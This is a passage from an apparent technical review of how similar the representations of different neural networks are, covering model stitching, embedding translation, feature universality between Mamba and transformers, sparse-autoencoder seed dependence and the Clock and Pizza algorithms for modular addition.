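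The largest recent change of training objective in language models is diffusion. An ordinary (autoregressive) model predicts the next token from the ones before it, while a diffusion model learns to recover a whole sequence from a corrupted version. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) studied the diffusion model LLaDA, the autoregressive model Qwen2.5, and Dream-7B, a diffusion model trained starting from Qwen2.5's weights. It used the cosine similarity between consecutive layers to measure how much each layer changes a token's representation.

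LLaDA's layers 1 to 13 barely changed the representation, with similarities above 0.95, and most of the change came later. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau, and Dream's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's. Skipping layers therefore hurt LLaDA less. It kept 94% of its score on a school mathematics benchmark with six layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% with four skipped.

The Dream result suggests that trained starting weights, unlike random ones, can have a lasting effect even when the objective changes. The comparison between LLaDA and Qwen2.5 is weaker evidence about the objective, because the models also differ in developer and training data. The profiles describe only how each model's representations change from layer to layer, so two models with identical profiles could still arrange their inputs differently.

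### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on example answers (instruction tuning) and often then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), LLaDA's layer-to-layer similarity curves had broadly the same shape before and after instruction tuning. This is weak evidence that instruction tuning preserves representations, because the curves again compare layers within each model. The result does not cover reinforcement learning.

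Shi and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning only in theory. In a small task with three features, a run can settle on one of two outcomes, depending on whether it starts below or above an unstable policy. If q is the probability of starting below it, two independent runs reach the same outcome with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This is 0.82 for q = 0.1 but 0.5 for q = 0.5. Two copies of one pretrained model could therefore end up with different representations after identical reinforcement learning. Under some conditions, replaying earlier training data removes the split. Whether anything similar happens in a full-sized model remains to be tested, and the researchers propose an experiment comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

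### Which factors matter most

The studies use different networks, measures and tolerances, so any ranking is rough. From the largest effect to the smallest, the comparisons suggest this order:

| What changed | Effect on neighbours | Effect on distances or overall layout |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive objective, in small image networks | Large: all 64 pairs failed the test | Large |
| Architecture, transformer against Mamba | Small at matching depth | Large: one dominant direction against an even spread |
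| Training data, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Not measured | Small in early layers, larger in later ones |
| Weight decay removed, in small image networks | Within tolerance in all 96 pairs with enough data | Small but measurable |
| Random seed only | Small | Small |

The top two rows are the least certain. The image networks had to agree within a strict tolerance, while the language-model comparison had no threshold for agreement, so the objective may not matter more than the architecture. The position of training data is also uncertain, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are so similar.

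Directly comparing the effects of architecture and data would require training two architectures on each of two datasets, with several seeds for each combination. Runs that differ only in seed would give a baseline, and researchers could then test whether changing the architecture or changing the data lowers similarity more. Maheswaranathan and colleagues came closest to this design, but they varied only the networks and trained all the networks for a given task on the same kind of data.

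None of these studies compares a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, with an ordinary transformer trained on the same text. They also don't compare a language model with its own version from before reinforcement learning, which would be a simple experiment for any developer that keeps both sets of weights.

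## Can part of one network be replaced by part of another?

Most of the comparisons so far scored how similar two networks' activations were. A more practical test, called model stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and checks whether the combined network still performs the task. Researchers first took successful stitches as evidence that independently trained networks learn similar representations. Later experiments showed that stitching can also succeed between representations that have almost nothing in common.

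### How stitching works

Take two trained networks, A and B, that do the same task, such as sorting photographs into ten categories.

1. Cut A after one of its layers and keep the early part, which turns an image into a representation.
2. Cut B after one of its layers and keep the late part, which turns a representation into an answer.
3. Freeze both parts, so that further training cannot change their weights.
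4. Put a small stitching layer between them and train only that layer on the task.
5. Measure the stitched network's error on test images and subtract B's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

In symbols,

stitched network(x) = late_B( early_A(x) W + b )

stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of B

Training adjusts only the matrix W and the shift b. If B misclassifies 5% of the test images and the stitched network 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero means B's late layers work as well with A's early layers as with B's own, and a negative penalty means they work better with A's.

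The stitching layer has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task itself. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid with one list of numbers for each position in the image, and the stitching layer applies the same affine map at every position. In a transformer, it applies the same map to every token, so in both cases it can recombine units but cannot move information between positions.

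Stitching tests whether the late layers can use a representation, whereas a score such as CKA measures its geometry. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) illustrates the difference with two thought experiments. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer can ignore the extra units. Shuffling the grid positions in the same way for every image leaves CKA at 1, but it destroys the spatial arrangement that the later layers rely on, and a stitching layer that treats every position alike can't restore it. The stretched copy in the earlier worked example, whose CKA with the original was 0.47, would pass a stitching test perfectly, because doubling its first coordinate and halving its second recovers the original.

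Stitching results can also depend on direction, since network A's early layers may work in network B even when B's do not work in A. CKA is symmetric, so it can show that two representations differ but not which one is more useful.

The two approaches are still mathematically related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment can bound the error of a stitched network on new data. Such a bound limits the error of stitching well-aligned representations, but it does not rule out a good stitch between poorly aligned ones.

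### The early successes

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the stitching layer to test whether different networks capture the same visual information. They stitched the early layers of other networks into AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. One of these networks was trained on scene photographs from the Places dataset instead of on the objects in ImageNet. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary, some of that network's early layers were compatible with AlexNet.

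Lenc and Vedaldi also found that a map that reproduces a representation more closely can make it less usable, a problem that became central later. They trained linear maps to undo the change in AlexNet's activations when an image is turned upside down. From the third convolutional layer onwards, a map trained on the classification task gave a much lower classification error than one fitted to the original activations, even though the fitted map reproduced those activations more closely.

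Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test their Anna Karenina scenario, the forerunner of the Platonic hypothesis. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, using four sizes of ResNet and a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer on CIFAR-5m. Wherever they joined the two networks in a pair, the stitched network's error was within about 3 percentage points of the original's.

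They then compared supervised networks, which learn from labelled images, with self-supervised ones, which learn a representation without labels and use labels only to train a final linear classifier. On ImageNet, they used ResNet-50s and trained the self-supervised networks with SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. Stitching the early layers of a self-supervised network into the supervised one lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points. On CIFAR-10, CKA between a SimCLR network and a supervised one ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the largest stitching penalty was 3 points, about the same as between two supervised networks with different seeds. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of network differed mostly in directions that did not matter for classification.

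Other experiments tested whether better networks learn better versions of the same representation. Early layers trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images improved a network trained on 10,000 when stitched into it, although CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0 at some layers. Early layers from wide networks improved narrow ones, but early layers from narrow networks did not improve wide ones. Even the first half of a network trained only to tell animals from vehicles could replace the first half of a standard network with about the same performance. The first half of a network trained with half of its labels randomised could also do this, but not that of a network trained with all labels randomised.

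### Fitting the activations or training on the task

There are two ways to choose the stitching layer. Task training, which the steps above use, adjusts W until the stitched network gives good answers. Direct matching ignores the task and looks for the W that brings A's activations X as close as possible to B's activations Y on the same inputs:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖ over all W

Direct matching is an ordinary least-squares problem that one matrix calculation solves. Csiszárik and colleagues compared it with task training on a ten-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10, and on an Inception V1 trained to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces. The networks in each pair differed only in their starting weights. On ResNet-20, task training nearly matched the original accuracy. Its worst result, from a cut after the first convolutional layer, was 80% of the original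 accuracy. Direct matching did well at many layers but much worse than task training overall, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers.

Least squares gives the most weight to the directions in which Y varies most, but B's late layers may depend on directions with little variation. The group tested this by limiting both methods to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Task training did better at every limit, so the directions with the most variation were not the most useful. CKA and SVCCA also give extra weight to these directions.

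The gap in accuracy could mean that direct matching is too strict or that task training is too lenient. While the group trained a stitching layer on the task, accuracy rose but CKA between the layer's output and B's real activations generally fell. In another experiment they stitched a network to itself, starting from a stitching layer that changed nothing, and penalised high CKA during training. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy stayed almost the same. A stitched network can therefore work well without reproducing the activations that B's late layers normally receive.

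### Why success may not show a match

The early experiments joined layers at the same position in two networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tried every combination of positions. They trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs of a first network, A, and a second network, B. Each layer of A worked at every position in B at the same relative depth or earlier, with accuracy near 90%, although they had expected it to match only one or two nearby layers. For instance, representations from near the end of A worked near the beginning of B. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

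The group offered two explanations. The first is that A's later layers might still contain what the late part of B needs, either because they retain more detail about the image than researchers usually assume or because the late part needs only the category, which every later layer of A contains. The second is that the stitching layer might "hack" B by producing activations that B never normally sees but still classifies correctly. To test this, the group measured how far the stitched activations were from B's real ones. Activations from task-trained stitches were usually farther away than those from directly matched stitches, but not by enough to settle the question.

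Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, challenged the usual interpretation more directly by stitching together networks known to rely on different information. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and ignore the colour, and another to name the colour and ignore the digit. Both were over 98% accurate on images where each digit always had its own colour. The researchers trained the stitching layer on these images. At every cut, joining the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network gave higher accuracy than the digit network had alone.

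In that experiment, the colour network's activations might still have contained some information about the digit's shape. The group therefore trained another network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the stitching layer only on colour patches. The stitched network's accuracy was 100% at every cut, while the digit network's own accuracy on digits was 99%.

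They obtained similar results with larger networks:

- They replaced A's activations with noise, scattered around one random centre for each category. From the third block of an ImageNet network onwards, the stitched network classified this noise with 97% to 100% accuracy. The ImageNet network's accuracy on its own photographs was 76%. At the first two blocks, accuracy was below 5%.
- They stitched an ImageNet network into one trained to recognise ten birds from spectrograms (pictures of sound) of their songs. Just before the last layer, the stitched network sorted ten ImageNet categories with 88% accuracy, against the birdsong network's 78% on birdsong. Accuracy was 15% at the first block and passed the baseline only at that last cut.
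- They cut an MNIST network and stitched it back together with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, particularly in the later layers.

Linear algebra explains why such stitches can succeed. Suppose A's last representation groups its inputs around ten centres c₁ to c₁₀, and B's classifier gives the ten answers at points t₁ to t₁₀. If the centres are linearly independent, as ten random vectors in ten or more dimensions almost certainly are, then some matrix W satisfies cᵢW = tᵢ for every i. W exists regardless of what the centres represent or how they are ordered. If the groups are tight enough, B will classify almost everything correctly. Smith and colleagues also attribute their results mainly to well-separated clusters, and accuracy dropped when they spread the noise more widely around each centre.

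They reject the idea that a shared model of reality could explain a match between photographs, birdsong and noise. They argue that successful stitches cannot support the Platonic hypothesis, which rests mainly on similarity scores, but they do not claim to refute it. They also object to using stitching to rank representations. The early layers of the colour network improved the digit network, and at some layers the reverse was also true, but two representations cannot each be better than the other.

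Most of these tests trained the stitching layer on a task that B had never learned, so they could be criticised as artificial. The coloured-digit experiment followed the standard procedure, with both networks already able to do the task, and it gave the same result.

### Controls

An untrained network is the simplest control. If the stitching layer were powerful enough to learn the task, it would succeed with any early layers, even random ones. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for untrained early layers when they cut late in the network, but a low one when they cut near the start. Hernandez and colleagues also found a low penalty at early positions. Together with the experiments on noise, this suggests that stitches near either end of a network are weak evidence, because untrained layers also succeed near the start and any well-clustered representation can succeed near the end,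 so success in the middle layers is more informative.

Another control is direct matching, which fits the stitching layer to reproduce B's real activations instead of training it on the task, where it only has to produce the right answers. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared direct matching with task training on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how often each method scored a layer as most similar to itself, and how often as most similar to the corresponding layer of a network with a different seed.

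| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Other seed, ResNet | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitch | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-trained stitches often failed to identify a layer as most similar to itself, because a stitch from some other layer gave slightly higher accuracy. On transformers, even the good methods rarely found the corresponding layer in another network. Random guessing among the 12 layers would succeed 8% of the time.

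Balogh and Jelasity also tested the hacking hypothesis with a more sensitive method than a distance measure. For each layer of B, they trained a detector to distinguish normal activations from unusual ones, then applied it to the output of the stitching layer. The detector could usually separate the outputs of task-trained stitches from real activations almost perfectly, even though B classified those outputs correctly. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detector classified the resulting activations as normal. This is good evidence for hacking in these networks, which were all image classifiers.

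Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity think that failure after task training is useful evidence of dissimilarity, since the method is so lenient. Smith and colleagues reply that the training may not have found a suitable map. Csiszárik and colleagues did find that training from random starting values sometimes got stuck, while starting from the directly matched solution worked consistently well.

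Direct matching doesn't solve the problem of networks that rely on different information. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, stitched a CIFAR-10 network that had learned to rely on a single coloured pixel, added to each training image to indicate its category, into a normal one. In the deep layers, both direct matching and task training reported high similarity. The group therefore changed the images used to train the stitching layer:

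1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until A's early layers represent it almost exactly as they represent the original.
2. Train the stitching layer on these generated images so that the stitched network responds to each one as B does.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If network A relies on a single pixel, a generated image needs only that pixel to be right for A to respond as it does to the original, and the rest of the image can be meaningless. Network B relies on the whole image, so its responses to such images are unhelpful, and the stitching layer cannot learn a useful map from them. If A and B rely on the same information, B also responds to the generated image as it does to the original.

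With this method, the similarity between the normal network and the pixel network quickly fell to chance. Similarity fell with depth most slowly for a copy of the same network, faster for one with another seed, faster still for one pretrained with SimCLR, and fastest for the pixel network. To check the generated images, the group trained stitching layers on them using the true labels instead of B's responses. The results resembled those of ordinary stitching, so the images had kept the information that A uses.

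Ordinary stitching had suggested that normal networks are similar to robust ones, which developers train to withstand adversarial examples (images with tiny changes that cause errors). With the generated images, the two kinds were much less similar, while pairs of robust networks remained the most similar. Both results held across several architectures, including vision transformers. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard for how similar two networks really are, and they tested only image classifiers. The stricter method may also understate similarity, because a normal network can respond oddly to noise-like images for reasons that have little to do with how it handles photographs.

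### Joining networks without a trained stitch

If two networks arrange their inputs in the same way up to a rotation, it should be possible to join them without training a stitching layer at all. Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, do this by changing what the networks pass on. They choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor:

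relative representation of x = ( cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(aₘ)) )

Here f(x) is the network's usual representation and a₁ to aₘ are the anchors. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the representations does not change the cosines. A late part trained on one network's relative representations can therefore, in principle, use another network's without further training.

In the worked example with four inputs, suppose A and B are the anchors. Input C then has the relative representation (−0.6, −1) in both the original layout and the rotated copy. In the stretched copy it is (0.6, −1), so a late part trained on the original would process it incorrectly. A trained stitch would handle the stretched copy easily. Joining networks through cosines is therefore a stricter test than stitching, because it requires the geometry to match as well as the information. It also requires the same anchors, or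 at least corresponding ones, in both networks, and the results depend on the choice of anchors. Moschella and colleagues suggest that other similarity functions could make the method insensitive to further transformations.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the need for corresponding inputs. They used text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can find similar texts. Their method, vec2vec, takes a collection of vectors from each of two models, with no texts in common. It learns to translate each model's vectors into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Training has three requirements: a second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the similarities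 between vectors.

This can work only if the two collections have nearly the same shape and that shape is irregular enough. The four inputs of the worked example form a rectangle, which looks the same after half a turn, so nobody could tell from the shape alone whether a given corner was A or D. Large collections of text embeddings evidently have fewer such ambiguities, since Jha and colleagues reported that translated vectors were close to the real ones for models that differed in architecture, size and training data. This creates a security risk, because someone who obtained a database of vectors without the model that produced them could infer sensitive information about the texts.

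A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), reports that the original training is unstable and takes a lot of compute. Its method instead guesses which vectors match, fits a linear map to those pairs, and repeatedly improves the fit. The success of a linear map supports the idea that text-embedding models share much of their geometry.

Translation of this kind partly avoids the objection raised by Smith and colleagues. A stitched classifier only has to put an input in the right one of ten groups, but a translated text has to end up near its own counterpart among many others. The results are narrower, though, because the models all receive text and are trained to place related texts close together, and the method translates their final outputs, not the activations of intermediate layers. They therefore provide little evidence about agreement between text and images.

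### Large language models

The stitching experiments above all used image networks. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues suggested extending them to language, and Athanasiadis and colleagues still list other tasks and modalities as future work. Stitching language models with different architectures also poses a practical difficulty, because the usual stitching layer for transformers maps each token's activations separately, so both models must split text into the same tokens. Pythia and Mamba do, so they are a suitable pair for testing whether the late layers of a state-space model can use a transformer's activations. Their high neighbour overlap does not show that this would work, because Mamba's late layers might not work well with the single dominant direction in Pythia's activations, although a linear stitching layer could shrink that direction.

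Such an experiment would need the same controls as the image studies. Matching a few clusters is less likely to be enough for next-word prediction than for a ten-category task, since the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. But a stitching layer trained on the task could still produce activations that do not normally occur in the receiving model. Researchers also use linear maps between language models to move probes and steering vectors, which requires only that particular directions carry over, not that one model can run on another's activations.

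## Do different networks learn the same features and carry out the same computations?

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, but a successful stitch doesn't show what the two networks have in common. Interpretability researchers want to know whether universality holds, meaning that independently trained networks contain the same features and combine them in the same circuits.

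According to Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the claim that features and circuits recur across models goes back to Olah and colleagues (2020), who also proposed that features are the basic units of a network and that its weights connect them into circuits. If the claim is largely true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits to consult when they study a new model. If every model's circuits are different, it is harder to justify so much manual work on one model, and automated methods would be a better use of effort.

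Sharing a circuit, the strongest of the five senses of "alike", can mean two things. In Gurnee and colleagues' terms, two networks that both sort lists correctly share an algorithm only if they sort in the same steps, and share an implementation only if their individual components do the same specialised jobs. Most of the experiments below test whether individual units in two networks respond to the same inputs, which is part of sharing an implementation.

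### Matching features

Features have no natural order, so researchers look for each feature's best partner in the other model:

1. Run both models on the same text and record how strongly every feature activates on every token.
2. For a feature in model A, calculate the correlation between its activations and those of each feature in model B.
3. Keep the highest correlation.
4. Repeat the search among unrelated features and compare the two results.

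The last step matters because the highest of many correlations is well above zero even by chance, just as the best of many layer pairs was in the comparisons of images and text. For their baseline, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer of model B with random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures carry nearly the same information, but they no longer correspond to single neurons. The difference between the two searches, averaged over the other models, is the excess correlation:

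excess correlation = average over models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

Some studies compare the sets of tokens on which two features fire, ignoring how strongly they fire. Others compare the features' directions, which works only when both features come from the same activation space, as with two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one model. Neither method measures the features' effects on later layers, which can differ even when two features fire on the same words.

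### Mamba and transformers

Three studies have compared the features of Mamba, a state-space model, with those of a transformer. Their headline results range from near-complete agreement between the two models to almost none.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba-130M with the transformer Pythia-160M. As with the larger Pythia and Mamba models compared earlier, the shared tokens and training text leave architecture as the main difference. Single neurons gave almost no matches, and Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's neurons anyway. The group therefore trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of each model. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the best partner among all of Mamba's features, using a million tokens of web text. They also ran the search in two cases where less had changed:

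| Where the partner comes from | What differs from the original | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE training only | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | Also the model's starting weights and data order | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | Also the architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 therefore appears when only the SAE changes. Retraining the model lowers the score by another 0.05, and switching the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. For over 60% of Pythia's features, the best correlation was about the same in Mamba as in the other Pythia model. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one near layer 10 of Mamba's 24. Results for RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, were similar but slightly lower.

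The measured gap between architectures may be slightly too small, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offered twice as many candidate matches as the second Pythia model. Simple features also raise the average correlation. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, which any model reading the same tokens has to distinguish. Features for broader themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both features in a pair responded to the theme but fired most strongly on different examples. Features below 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning. The neuron comparison also doesn't measure how well unrelated SAE features would match by chance.

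In two small models trained on the same text, changing the architecture altered the features that SAEs found only slightly more than changing the random seed did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may miss rare features, which could differ more between architectures.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature of the smaller transformer Pythia-70M. They recorded which features in the middle layer of each model were active on each of 10 million Wikipedia tokens. They then scored each pair of Mamba and Pythia features by the Jaccard similarity of the sets of tokens on which they were active (the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union). A Mamba feature counted as aligned if it scored above 0.35 with at least one Pythia feature.

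The best scores of all 12,288 Mamba features lay between 0.234 and 0.411, and the group chose the cut-off after seeing this range. All but three features were above it. But 0.35 is not a high score. Two features that fire equally often reach it if they share about half of their tokens. Unrelated features can also reach it if they fire often enough. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction f of the tokens, their expected score is about

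f / (2 − f)

The chance level is 0.005 if each feature fires on 1% of tokens, but 0.33 if each fires on half of them. Searching for the best partner raises it further, especially with 32,768 features in Pythia's dictionary (the set of features its SAE learned). Nagaraj and colleagues did not measure this level. They describe their cut-offs as a way to divide the data, and say that future work should establish a baseline from random pairs. The narrow range also fits poorly with the earlier study, in which over 30% of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

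The difference in dictionary size also complicates their explanation of the few exceptions. One Pythia feature fired only on the line break after a time in a table. Its closest partner in Mamba fired there too, but also on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and fragments of foreign words. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to pack unrelated formatting details together. A smaller dictionary could produce the same mixture, because it has fewer features to divide the details among. They concede this and present their explanation as a hypothesis. Their method can find the closest Pythia feature for each Mamba feature, but it cannot measure what share of features the two models have in common.

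Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer. They also report an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23, and conclude that features that look alike often encode different information. These results come from one paragraph in an appendix to a study mainly about improving Mamba's performance. The paragraph does not define what makes a feature transferable.

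The transformer, GPT-2 Small, also differed from the other model in its training text and tokenizer. The group's SAE compressed 768 activations to 230 numbers, while the other two studies expanded activations into thousands of features, so "feature" means something different here. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence about how architecture affects features.

Mohan and colleagues do report one difference in function. When they disabled the parts of each model that they had linked to particular facts, Mamba's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose for all nine kinds of fact, by a factor of 1.5 to 5.7, while GPT-2's fell for seven of the nine. They infer that Mamba stores facts in a small number of overlapping parts. But disabling the parts of GPT-2 that hold a fact should not improve its predictions, so the method may have failed to find those parts.

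| Study | What it counted | Result | What the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Correlation with the best partner, compared with changes of seed | 0.74, against 0.76 for another model seed | Architecture adds little to the effect of the seed in small models |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Mamba features with a best Jaccard score above 0.35 | 99.98% | Which features are closest, but not how many are shared |
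| Mohan and colleagues | "Transferable" features, without a stated criterion | 5% | No reliable estimate of the effect of architecture |

The studies would not necessarily conflict even if all their numbers were sound, because two models could have features that fire on the same text but affect predictions differently. Researchers could test this by disabling matched features in Mamba and Pythia and checking whether both models' predictions change in the same way.

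### The induction circuit

Wang and colleagues also compared how the two architectures perform induction, a simple form of learning from context. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, then when A appears again, the model predicts B. Transformers do this with two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of B records that B came after A. When A appears again, an induction head uses this record to find B's position and copies B from it.

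Mamba has no attention heads, so the group used path patching to find the parts responsible. They ran Mamba on sequences of the form A, B, …, A, replaced one internal quantity with the value it would have had if B had been a different token, and measured how much the model's score for B fell. Replacing the running state at layer 17 of 24 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing it at any other layer lowered the score by no more than about 2 points. The information reached the layer 17 state one token after B, where a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, had already combined A and B.

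Both architectures therefore store B under the label A and look it up when A returns, but they implement this algorithm with different parts. The group doesn't know why Mamba writes the information one token late, but saw the same delay in an early look at another task, completing a sentence with the right person's name.

This is good evidence that Mamba has a counterpart to one transformer circuit, but induction is among the simplest circuits known, and Wang and colleagues compared the circuits by inspection. Networks that share an algorithm may also perform differently. Mohan and colleagues found that induction in Mamba builds up gradually and needs a longer context than in transformers, which can copy the token immediately.

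### Neurons shared between seeds

Universality across random seeds gives a rough upper limit on the universality to expect across larger changes, such as a new architecture. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, on 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no principled cut-off exists. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

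The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. They were inactive on most text but sometimes fired very strongly, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific property. Some responded to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and one to medical writing. A neuron that had a close match in one of the other models usually had about equally close matches in all of them.

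*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study, found that universal neurons appear early in training and mostly remain universal afterward. Switching them off changed the models' predictions, while switching off all the other neurons had little effect. That small effect is surprising if universal neurons are as rare as Gurnee and colleagues report, so it needs independent confirmation.

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) also found units that respond to the same visual patterns in image networks with different architectures, tasks and kinds of supervision. These networks vary more than those in the GPT-2 study, but finding some shared units doesn't show that most units are shared.

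The models may have more in common than these percentages of 5% or less suggest, because a network's axes are largely a matter of chance. A feature that occupies one neuron in one model may be spread over many in another. SAEs can find such features because they look for directions instead of single neurons, but the features they find also depend on the random seed used to train them.

### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

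A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of features from which it can reconstruct a layer's activations. If a model had one true set of features and SAEs could find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations would learn the same set.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average similarity between the directions of paired features. The best-partner method, by contrast, can assign many features to the same partner. Each feature has one direction for reading it from the activations and another for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same partner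 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared. Among nine SAEs with different seeds, on average, about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the others. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, two seeds shared only 30%. Many unshared features still had a clear meaning. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded vaguely to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

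The share fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which discourages activity in general, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies that reported over 90% agreement on GPT-2 used L1 SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

Wang and colleagues also used an L1 penalty, which helps explain their average of 0.81 between SAEs trained on the same model. Their average also counts imperfect matches partially, whereas the 42% includes only pairs above a threshold.

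Features can also look universal because the SAEs that found them started from the same seed. Another group had reported that SAE features line up well between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection that group used had started from the same seed, so the agreement probably depends partly on the shared seed.

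Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Two dictionaries can divide the same space differently. One might have a general feature for words beginning with L, while another has separate features for individual words such as "lion". Seed dependence is therefore evidence against a unique list of features, but not evidence that two models represent different information. So any count of features missing from a second model should be compared with the number that go missing when only the SAE's seed changes.

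### Same answers, different workings

Networks can also give the same answers by different computations. The clearest example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), trained small networks on this task and found two different algorithms. Both start by placing each number a on a circle:

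a → (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

Here p is the number of hours on the dial, and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

The sum is 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is the position of 2.

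The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°, which is half of 420°. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. The network therefore has to give the same answer for opposite slices of the circle. The score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c is, up to a constant factor:

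- Clock: cos w(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Both scores are highest for the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. This distance is 0.5 for 9 and 5. It is 0 for 8 and 2, which lie opposite each other, so their midpoint gives no information about the sum. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. A network can also combine several circles with different values of k, so that a small factor on one circle matters less.

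The two algorithms start from the same circular features, so two networks could have identical representations in their first layer and still compute the answer differently. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

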